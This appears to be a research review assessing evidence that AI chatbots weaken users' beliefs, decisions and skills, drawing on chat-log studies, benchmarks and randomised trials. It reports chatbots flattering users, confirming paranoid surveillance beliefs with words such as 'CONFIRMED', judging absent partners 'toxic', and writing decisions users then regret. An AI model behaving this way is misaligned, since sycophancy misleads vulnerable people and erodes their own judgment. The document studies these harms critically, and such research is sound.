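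The sample came from ordinary consumer use between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment. Where it rated that potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of "actualized" disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

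To see what the flagged conversations had in common, the team asked Opus to briefly describe the behaviour in each one. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. This protected users' privacy because no researcher had to read their conversations, but it also meant that researchers couldn't read a surprising case in the main sample to check whether the model had understood it.

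### What the conversations contained

The table combines rates from the paper with approximate odds from Anthropic's summary of the study. The middle column shows the paper's conversation counts as shares of the sample.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | About 1 in 2,100 | 0.53% | None found |
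| Action | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.88% | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

Reality distortion is the most common kind among severe cases, but action distortion is the most common when moderate cases are included, with 13,172 conversations against 7,200 for reality distortion. Moderate cases matter for loss of agency because someone who regularly asks a chatbot what to do could reach the moderate level without any crisis or delusion.

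About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. (The chart in Anthropic's summary shows nearly 9.5% for relationships, and neither document explains the difference.) The rate was under 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. An average across all use is therefore a poor guide to the rate for someone who mostly asks about their marriage.

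In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. Users asked what to say, sent the text mostly unchanged, and came back for the next message. In another group, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In the worst cases of reality distortion, users described technical glitches or social media posts as evidence that people were spying on them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

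Users had usually asked for these answers. Reality distortion potential came most often from sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with or flatters the user instead of being accurate, and much less often from invented facts. These conversations tended to escalate as users built further beliefs on each confirmation. Conversations about values and actions were more often stable, with users returning to ask about one decision after another.

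All four amplifying factors were associated with higher disempowerment potential. Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about 1 in 300 conversations, while severe dependence appeared in about 1 in 2,500. The association is plausible but partly a product of the method. The same model rated both the amplifying factors and disempowerment potential from the same transcript, and its instructions for rating reality distortion included treating mental health crises as high-stakes and considering the user's potential distress. The same answer from Claude could therefore get a higher rating if the user was vulnerable.

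### From potential to harm

Going by the counts above, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it. About one in fifty conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

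Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people may never realise what happened or may not go back to tell the chatbot. This is a good point, especially for reality distortion, where most affected users still held the belief when the conversation ended. But some of the signs could also be misleading. People regret messages they wrote themselves, particularly when the recipient blocks them, so regret doesn't show that a message was inauthentic. Someone might also say "This makes so much sense" after a correct explanation. Anthropic's summary calls the evidence reasonable "but not confirmation", which is more cautious than the word "actualized" suggests.

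Classification errors matter more when the event being measured is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares its measurements to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same applies to a rate of 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues checked their main ratings against human labels on only 50 conversations, and they say their figures are not precise estimates.

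The study also has no comparison group. A user whose chatbot tells them to leave their partner might have heard the same advice from a friend, who might have given it more enthusiastically and with no better evidence. Logs can't show what would have happened otherwise, so they can't establish that Claude left these users worse off.

Later writers have sometimes treated the potential for harm as harm. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a paper on chatbot design, describes conversations with moderate or high disempowerment potential as "those moving them toward actions misaligned with their values", but the study measured whether conversations could do this. A company that made the same mistake in a risk assessment would report the 0.88% figure for action distortion as a rate of harm, although the study found signs of harm in about one-fiftieth as many conversations.

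### One conversation at a time

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and didn't follow users from one to the next. They argue that small distortions compound, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation that reflects it, but their method can't detect this. The claimant's two years would appear as hundreds of separate chats about benefits, the landlord and job offers, most of them probably rated none or mild. The method can detect dependence when a user mentions it or consults Claude compulsively within one conversation, but not when someone asks for a decision in a short chat every day.

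Counting conversations also makes it hard to say how many people are affected. A thousand flagged conversations could come from a thousand people or from far fewer heavy users. OpenAI avoided this problem by counting users. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. But these percentages describe users' emotional state and can't be compared with Claude's rates. OpenAI also did not estimate how many people had handed over their decisions.

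In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) followed people across conversations, using 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. They used a language model to label each message and found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

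This study starts from reported harm and works backwards, so it has stronger evidence that something went wrong than Sharma and colleagues had. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events that the logs described. But Moore and colleagues chose their participants because of the harm and left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can't show how common such cases are. It also has no comparison group of long-term users who came to no harm, which makes it hard to tell whether 80% sycophancy is unusual. Even so, its method is closer to what a study of the benefits claimant would need. Such a study would need a person's whole history with a chatbot and some outside evidence of how they are doing.

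### The rise over time and users' approval

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They analysed 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but the share rose over several months instead of jumping when the models came out. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it less likely that worse models explain the rise. Users did move towards riskier topics, but the rates also rose within those topics, so this shift does not fully explain the rise. People may have become more willing to discuss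 their problems with Claude, or more vulnerable users may have started to leave ratings.

The rise could also come from a change in what people rate. As models improve, fewer users complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback even if they are no more common overall. This explanation fits the data quite well, since software's share of rated conversations fell and the share of positive ratings rose from 76% to 84%. Longer conversations might also have contributed, because the disempowerment ratings depend partly on repeated behaviour. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that ordinary use of Claude became more disempowering.

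Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. Their ratings were also more positive than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but less positive when they showed signs of having acted against their values. The lower ratings are unsurprising because regret was one of those signs.

The higher approval held within each topic, but timing could explain part of it. Both approval and disempowerment potential rose over the period, so flagged conversations came disproportionately from months when approval was higher across all conversations. This could account for a difference of up to about four percentage points. Approval also applied to the whole conversation, and users had no alternative answer for comparison. They may have liked Claude's warmth or practical help and not noticed that it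 was making decisions for them.

Approval matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which predicts which answer people would like best, favours disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so it neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

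The test set a low bar for disempowerment. In one conversation, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1pm asks the chatbot to decide whether to keep working on a report. The two candidate answers both tell the user to eat and then go back to work. The grader marked the first as disempowering because it gave orders, and the second as acceptable because it added that the user knew their own situation best. The preference model favoured the first, as would many people in the user's position. Such answers might weaken someone's habit of deciding for themselves if repeated over years, but a single instance is poor evidence of harm.

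### Who can check the results

*Who's in Charge?* has four authors. Two worked at Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who designed and ran all the analysis. The other two, from the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, supervised. Anthropic supplied the conversations, and its models took part in them and rated them. If Claude tends to judge flattering answers reasonable when writing them, it may also rate them leniently. But Anthropic published results that reflect badly on its product, so deliberate understatement seems less likely. The paper was also on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, a major research conference, but outside researchers can't examine the private conversations.

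Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other developers could run the same analysis. As of December 2026, none appears to have published a replication. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares the categories with existing learning objectives for AI literacy, but this comparison doesn't test the categories.

The closest follow-up, also from Anthropic, is *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, and found that roughly 6% asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The pattern supports the earlier finding that personal topics carry more risk. But sycophancy is only one route to disempowerment, since a person could also let an accurate, unflattering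 chatbot make all their decisions.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The Stanford researchers designed their own categories for 249,834 Claude conversations from spring 2026, although Anthropic supplied the data and ran the analysis. They found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%. Users also copied answers unchanged less often when the stakes were higher.

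The two studies are compatible because Shao and colleagues measured who directs a task. On their scale, users often have little agency when Claude makes a presentation for them, though this seldom matters much for their values. But someone who spends 100 exchanges directing Claude to write romantic messages might count as leading. A person can therefore score high for control while gradually handing over the decisions they care about most.

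For other companies' chatbots, researchers can use conversations that users have made public or agreed to share. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of answers and replies, mostly from ChatGPT but also from Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. When an answer contained something to check, users questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. About 32% of such answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written-out web address. This matters for epistemic degradation because a tenant who wants to verify a savings limit needs a source to look at. The logs can't show whether people checked elsewhere, and people who share their conversations may not be typical.

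In the conversations Sharma and colleagues flagged, users resisted much less and rarely pushed back on Claude's moral verdicts. But pushback is an ambiguous sign of independence. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Some of the users who pushed back were criticising a balanced answer or adding more one-sided detail until Claude agreed with them.

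## Experiments on agency and on what people believe

Randomised experiments are the best evidence that AI causes a harm because they can show how users would have fared without the chatbot, which conversation logs can't. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so any large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. However, most of these experiments last a few weeks at most.

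Researchers often report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people vary. A difference of 0.2 SD is small, and means that the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 58% of the other group.

### How models treat users' decisions

Some tests of agency examine models instead of people. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment. Their benchmark scores models on six behaviours that they think support agency. The table gives the average scores of 25 models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus.

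| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
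| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem but not for the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the messages and filtered out weak ones, leaving 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the responses. Each response starts with 10 points and loses points for each fault. Under "encourage learning", a response loses 7 points for giving the final answer, 5 for offering a method that requires no thought, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. In one test, a student wanted help understanding why a statistic called adjusted R-squared kept falling. One Claude model asked what the statistic might be penalising, suggested an experiment and kept all 10 points. Another explained the answer outright and scored zero, the minimum, because its deductions came to 18 points.

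Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. They averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions, while xAI's models averaged 17.8%. Scores also changed quickly between generations. On social boundaries, they fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models.

The scores depend on contestable views about what supports agency. A model that gives the benefits claimant a firm, well-argued recommendation about a job loses points, although the claimant could still reject it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this and discourage developers from trying to maximise the score. They also had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others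 was 0.32. The model grades fairly consistently, but people don't seem to agree on what counts as supporting agency.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They turned material from HumanAgencyBench and 25 other benchmarks into pass-or-fail criteria, then ran ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, through conversations of up to six turns with simulated users. On the HumanAgencyBench criteria, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8%. Because the method changed, these figures can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

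The simulated users were also unusually pushy. Experts who reviewed a sample thought that 71% of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. In one, a user considering a job in another city kept demanding a definite answer until GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The model went back to discussing trade-offs when the user objected. Real users do sometimes insist like this, but failure rates under pressure are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second overall, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Outside experts checked a sample of its verdicts, and the majority agreed with 83% of them.

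### Emotional dependence and time away from AI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and MIT assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questionnaires, which scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence.

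People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that changes in loneliness during the month could therefore reflect trends in the whole population.

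In a smaller five-week experiment in 2024, 89 people used a chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day, while a comparison group of 60 carried on as normal. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that the first group felt more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependency. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to create versions that sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with versions that avoided a relationship, those that sought one raised sadness at the end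 of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and raised reliance by just under 3 points.

These versions' lead in how engaging participants found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, much as Reddit posts about grief surged when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

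The topic affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. People who discussed emotional subjects scored about 9 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month. But the reliance measure includes acting on the chatbot's advice, which is sensible if the advice is good.

Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the main assistants in their browsers. Most used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD during the trial and 0.16 SD two weeks after it ended. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would normally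 have sought from AI.

At the later follow-up, the two-week group also scored 0.18 SD higher on feelings of autonomy and of competence. The autonomy result is the closest of these findings to loss of agency, but it needs cautious interpretation. The difference was absent at the end of the two weeks, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up. Participants might also have felt capable simply because they had just earned $80 by managing without AI. The trial also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

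Chatbots designed for well-being may do better. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people assigned to an app called Flourish reported positive feelings 0.33 SD higher than a control group after six weeks. Results vary with the product and the conversation, so a general claim that chatbots harm or help people emotionally has little support.

### Sycophantic advice

In the chat logs, sycophancy was linked to distorted beliefs. Researchers can study sycophancy fairly easily in an experiment by telling one chatbot to agree with users and another not to. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. People who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They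 were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, yet they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

An exploratory analysis in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title suggests one reason. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view.

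The effects were larger in two further experiments, with 1,605 people, which used written dilemmas where online commenters had judged the person facing the dilemma to be in the wrong. In one of them, it made no significant difference whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. A flattering friend might therefore do as much damage per conversation as a flattering AI, but friends seem to flatter less. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

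These results don't fully isolate the effect of flattery. In the written dilemmas, the alternative reply sided with the commenters against the participant, so the difference combines the effects of praise and criticism. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Participants' willingness to apologise, measured just after the chat, is also only an intention.

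In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed the first problem by adding a neutral chatbot. In their three-week main trial, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

People in both the sycophantic and neutral groups still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but in the sycophantic group the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD). That group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life, at 5.51 against 5.70 (0.20 SD), although it spent no less time with other people. The trial found no significant effect on intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. The sycophantic chatbot also didn't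 leave people more certain of their views than the neutral one did.

Over three weeks, sycophancy affected where people wanted to get advice more than it affected how they reasoned. This could still matter for the benefits claimant, who might stop asking a brother-in-law who disagrees. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

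However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system gave bad reasons for it.

### Skills with and without help

Researchers can test whether AI help weakens a skill by letting people practise with AI and then testing them without it. Bastani and colleagues did this with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey, using GPT-4, which is now an old model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recounts that students given access to a basic GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later unaided exam.

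Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). The later result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students in the AI group also broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a fifth of the initial gain. Across 14 other studies, they calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD.

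How people used the tool helps reconcile the two trials. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9%, or roughly half a dozen students, had it do the work for them, and the advantage this gave their first essays was gone a week later. These students chose for themselves how to use the AI.

Better evidence comes from six experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes, which steered randomly chosen learners towards more active use of the same tool. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. Bastani and colleagues' trial counts among the four because it included a second version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers. In one of the remaining two, students learned no more from a more structured tutor than from ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance did not raise exam scores.

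Some people also learn well from an AI coach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

Studies that let people choose whether to get help are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Those who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

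A loss of persistence is more relevant to agency than a lower test score, which isn't a loss of agency in itself because people can manage without many skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance at the time, but made them less persistent and less successful on later tasks without it. A claimant who gives up on a difficult form sooner than before has lost some of the persistence that is useful for almost any decision.

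People can also misjudge how AI affects their abilities. Contractor and Reyes asked students in the group without AI how much it would have raised their scores a week later. These students guessed 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0, which was close to the measured gain. Trials of dependence rely mostly on what people say about themselves, so these misjudgments are a reason for caution about their results.

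### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments on belief concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Using larger models and tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects.

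These percentages are relative, so if a model normally moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement would raise that to about 15. Gains of this size also mean that a company can't judge the danger by testing only the version it releases, because someone who obtains the model's weights could train it further.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by producing a lot of relevant information quickly, so the errors might be a side effect of making more claims, and the result doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A developer that rewarded a model for changing minds would probably still make it less truthful, even without intending to.

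Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Sturgeon and colleagues cite the study because many researchers had considered such beliefs almost impossible to change.

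### Telling belief change from epistemic degradation

A successful correction and successful disinformation can get the same score on a scale that records only how far opinion moved. Such a scale measures belief change, which is a change in what people think, but misses epistemic degradation, which is a decline in how well they form and check beliefs.

False beliefs and degraded checking habits can each occur without the other. A tenant who learns the correct savings limit from a chatbot and then stops consulting the official guidance knows the limit but has lost the habit of checking. A tenant who accepts a wrong figure in the morning but looks it up in the afternoon still has that habit. The table lists measures that help to separate the two effects.

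| Measure | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion before and after a conversation | That a belief changed, but not whether it improved | Hackenburg and colleagues, on political issues |
| Accuracy of the chatbot's claims | Whether people received good evidence, but not how they used it | Hackenburg and colleagues, on the models' claims |
| Accuracy of the belief afterwards | Whether the change was a correction or an error | Costello and colleagues, on conspiracy theories |
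| Response to good and bad reasons | Whether people still weigh an argument before accepting it | Landes and colleagues, on moral advice |
| Intellectual humility | Whether people remain open to being wrong, by their own account | Ibrahim and colleagues, over three weeks |
| Unaided performance later | Whether people can still work something out alone | Contractor and Reyes, after a week |

Only the last three rows bear on degradation, and none directly measures checking. In a better experiment, researchers would give people a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, put the official guidance one click away, and record how often people open the guidance over several months. The researchers would then take the chatbot away and test whether people could still tell true claims from false ones. Many political questions have no simply correct answer, so for those the researchers would have to rely on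 how people respond to good and bad reasons.

### When everyone's answers become alike

A group can become worse at finding mistakes if its members all start to think alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) and Meincke and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that AI help with writing and brainstorming reduced the variety of ideas across a group.

Contractor and Reyes found no such effect in their students' essays. They used software to represent the meaning of each essay as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity was 0.788 without AI, where 1 would mean identical, and access to AI raised it by only 0.003. They suggest that their essay questions were open enough to allow many good answers.

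Other factors could also explain the result. About 30% of the students who were allowed AI didn't use it, and most of the rest wanted explanations more than finished text. Students with the same topic also received the same introductory reading. The measure probably captures an essay's subject better than its reasoning, so two essays with opposite conclusions about carbon capture could score as very similar. The result is reassuring about the wording and content of short essays, but it doesn't show whether people's reasoning becomes more alike.

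Similar answers aren't always bad, either. If AI led every tenant in the group chat to the right savings limit, they would be better off. The harm comes when they all depend on one source and nobody is left to notice when it is wrong.

### Longer periods and whole populations

The trials described here ranged from a single conversation to six weeks, while the claimant's habit took two years to form. Short trials are a poor guide to what happens later, because effects can move in different directions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's appeal fell in the same month that sadness at parting rose.

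Longer studies have other problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, but only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. A statistical correction for dropouts helps only if its assumptions about the missing people are right. The study also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so it can't rule out that unhappier people used companions more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed up with participants in the 2024 experiment after a year, but it looked for predictors of problematic use rather than the effects of the five weeks of assigned use.

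Harm that affects everyone at once is even harder to detect, because an experiment needs people who haven't been exposed. A tenant who agrees to avoid chatbots will still read the answers that neighbours paste into the group chat. If the neighbours stop checking the guidance, that tenant may stop too, and comparing them would then show no effect. Assigning whole schools or towns to different conditions would help, but only while some of them still use AI very little. Experiments on trust in courts or the press face the same problem.

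Zhao and colleagues argue that as non-users become rarer, researchers will increasingly have to ask users to stop using AI. This is practical, but it only measures how people change during a short break. If the habit of checking takes a year to come back, a two-week break would show no recovery, even if AI had caused people to lose the habit.

Another gap is that neither HumanAgencyBench nor ImpactBench measured effects on real users. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials to do this. Existing experiments support some of HumanAgencyBench's six behaviours better than others. "Encourage learning" has the best support, because in trials that steered learners towards active use, people often learned more when the tool made them do some of the work. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to "maintain social boundaries".

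Less evidence supports "Defer important decisions", although it is the behaviour closest to the claimant's case. Researchers could usefully test it by giving some people firm recommendations and others a set of considerations, then asking months later what they had decided and why. Without that evidence, a developer could train its model to end each recommendation with a reminder that the choice belongs to the user. This might well improve the model's score, even though the claimant might follow its advice as often as before.

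## Arguments and surveys about trust in institutions

The claim that AI erodes trust in institutions rests largely on argument, because researchers can't easily find people unaffected by AI for comparison. The available surveys and experiments test only parts of the claim.

### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which organisations such as courts and hospitals put into practice. In their view, an institution lasts only if people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. They think this belief depends on expertise, accountable decisions and human relationships, and they argue that AI weakens all three.

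On expertise, they argue that when an AI system gets things right, staff practise less, managers value them less, and newcomers no longer learn the job from the people they replace. When it gets things wrong, staff have to find and repair the errors, or the public suffers from them. A caseworker who approves a system's decisions on benefit claims all day may eventually be unable to spot a bad one.

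Accountable decisions need reasons that people can understand and challenge. Hartzog and Silbey ask readers to imagine a tax agency that demands $100,000 in back taxes because its new AI system produced that figure. The agency doesn't know how the system reached it but assumes that the system is unbiased and its arithmetic is correct. Without an explanation, the taxpayer can't challenge the agency's reasoning or tell whether it would treat a neighbour the same way. Hartzog and Silbey add that an AI system, unlike the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, has nothing at stake and so no motive to defy a superior. Petrov refused to pass on a warning of American missiles that turned out to be false.

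Their evidence on relationships comes partly from surveys. In one, by Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues, workers described coworkers who had sent them "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves. Of these workers, 49% now saw the sender as less reliable and 42% as less trustworthy. In another, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers.

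The final premise is that all this happens when people use AI "according to its design", even without a malfunction or a malicious user. Hartzog and Silbey say that protecting privacy and equality wouldn't prevent it. They discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson that public bodies keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can check the system, and avoid using AI wherever it would weaken legitimacy. But Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such rules would survive in organisations under pressure to save money and work faster.

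### Which premises are empirical

The claim that institutions need expertise and public reasons comes from sociology and legal theory, and few critics dispute it. The premises about what AI does are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. In the experiments on skills, AI help left some people worse at working alone and others better, largely depending on how they used it. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that an overworked agency will push its staff to use AI lazily, which is plausible, but they offer no study that follows an agency and measures this.

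Hartzog and Silbey's real-world examples don't test the premise about design on its own either. They call the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which used AI to analyse US federal data and monitor government employees, a future textbook case of institutional rot. But DOGE also eliminated the jobs of people who might have objected, a political choice that would have damaged the agencies with or without AI. They also cite Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration that reportedly made up studies. This looks like a malfunction, although they regard such errors as an unavoidable result of how these systems work.

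Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey don't say what AI-using institutions are supposed to be worse than. The objection appears in the abstract of a January 2026 reply, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare these institutions with ideal ones, such as transparent courts and universities devoted to free inquiry, but actual courts are slow and expensive. Perlman argues that for someone who can't afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to imperfect AI help is no help. The same is true for a benefits claimant whose only other option is a phone line that nobody answers.

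Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, finds this question "somewhat beside the point". In his reading, Hartzog and Silbey care about how institutions work inside as well as what they produce. Horwitz thinks the dispute is about how to handle risk. Perlman wants an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as treating the loss of an institution as so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Horwitz also points out that law school deans have reasons to embrace AI, and that Perlman disclosed using Claude to draft the reply.

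Horwitz worries instead about causes, because respect for roles and hierarchy was declining well before chatbots. In 2020, for example, reporters at *The New York Times* protested against a decision by the opinion editor, James Bennet, whose section was meant to be separate from theirs, and Bennet lost his job. AI may be speeding up a change that people had already chosen.

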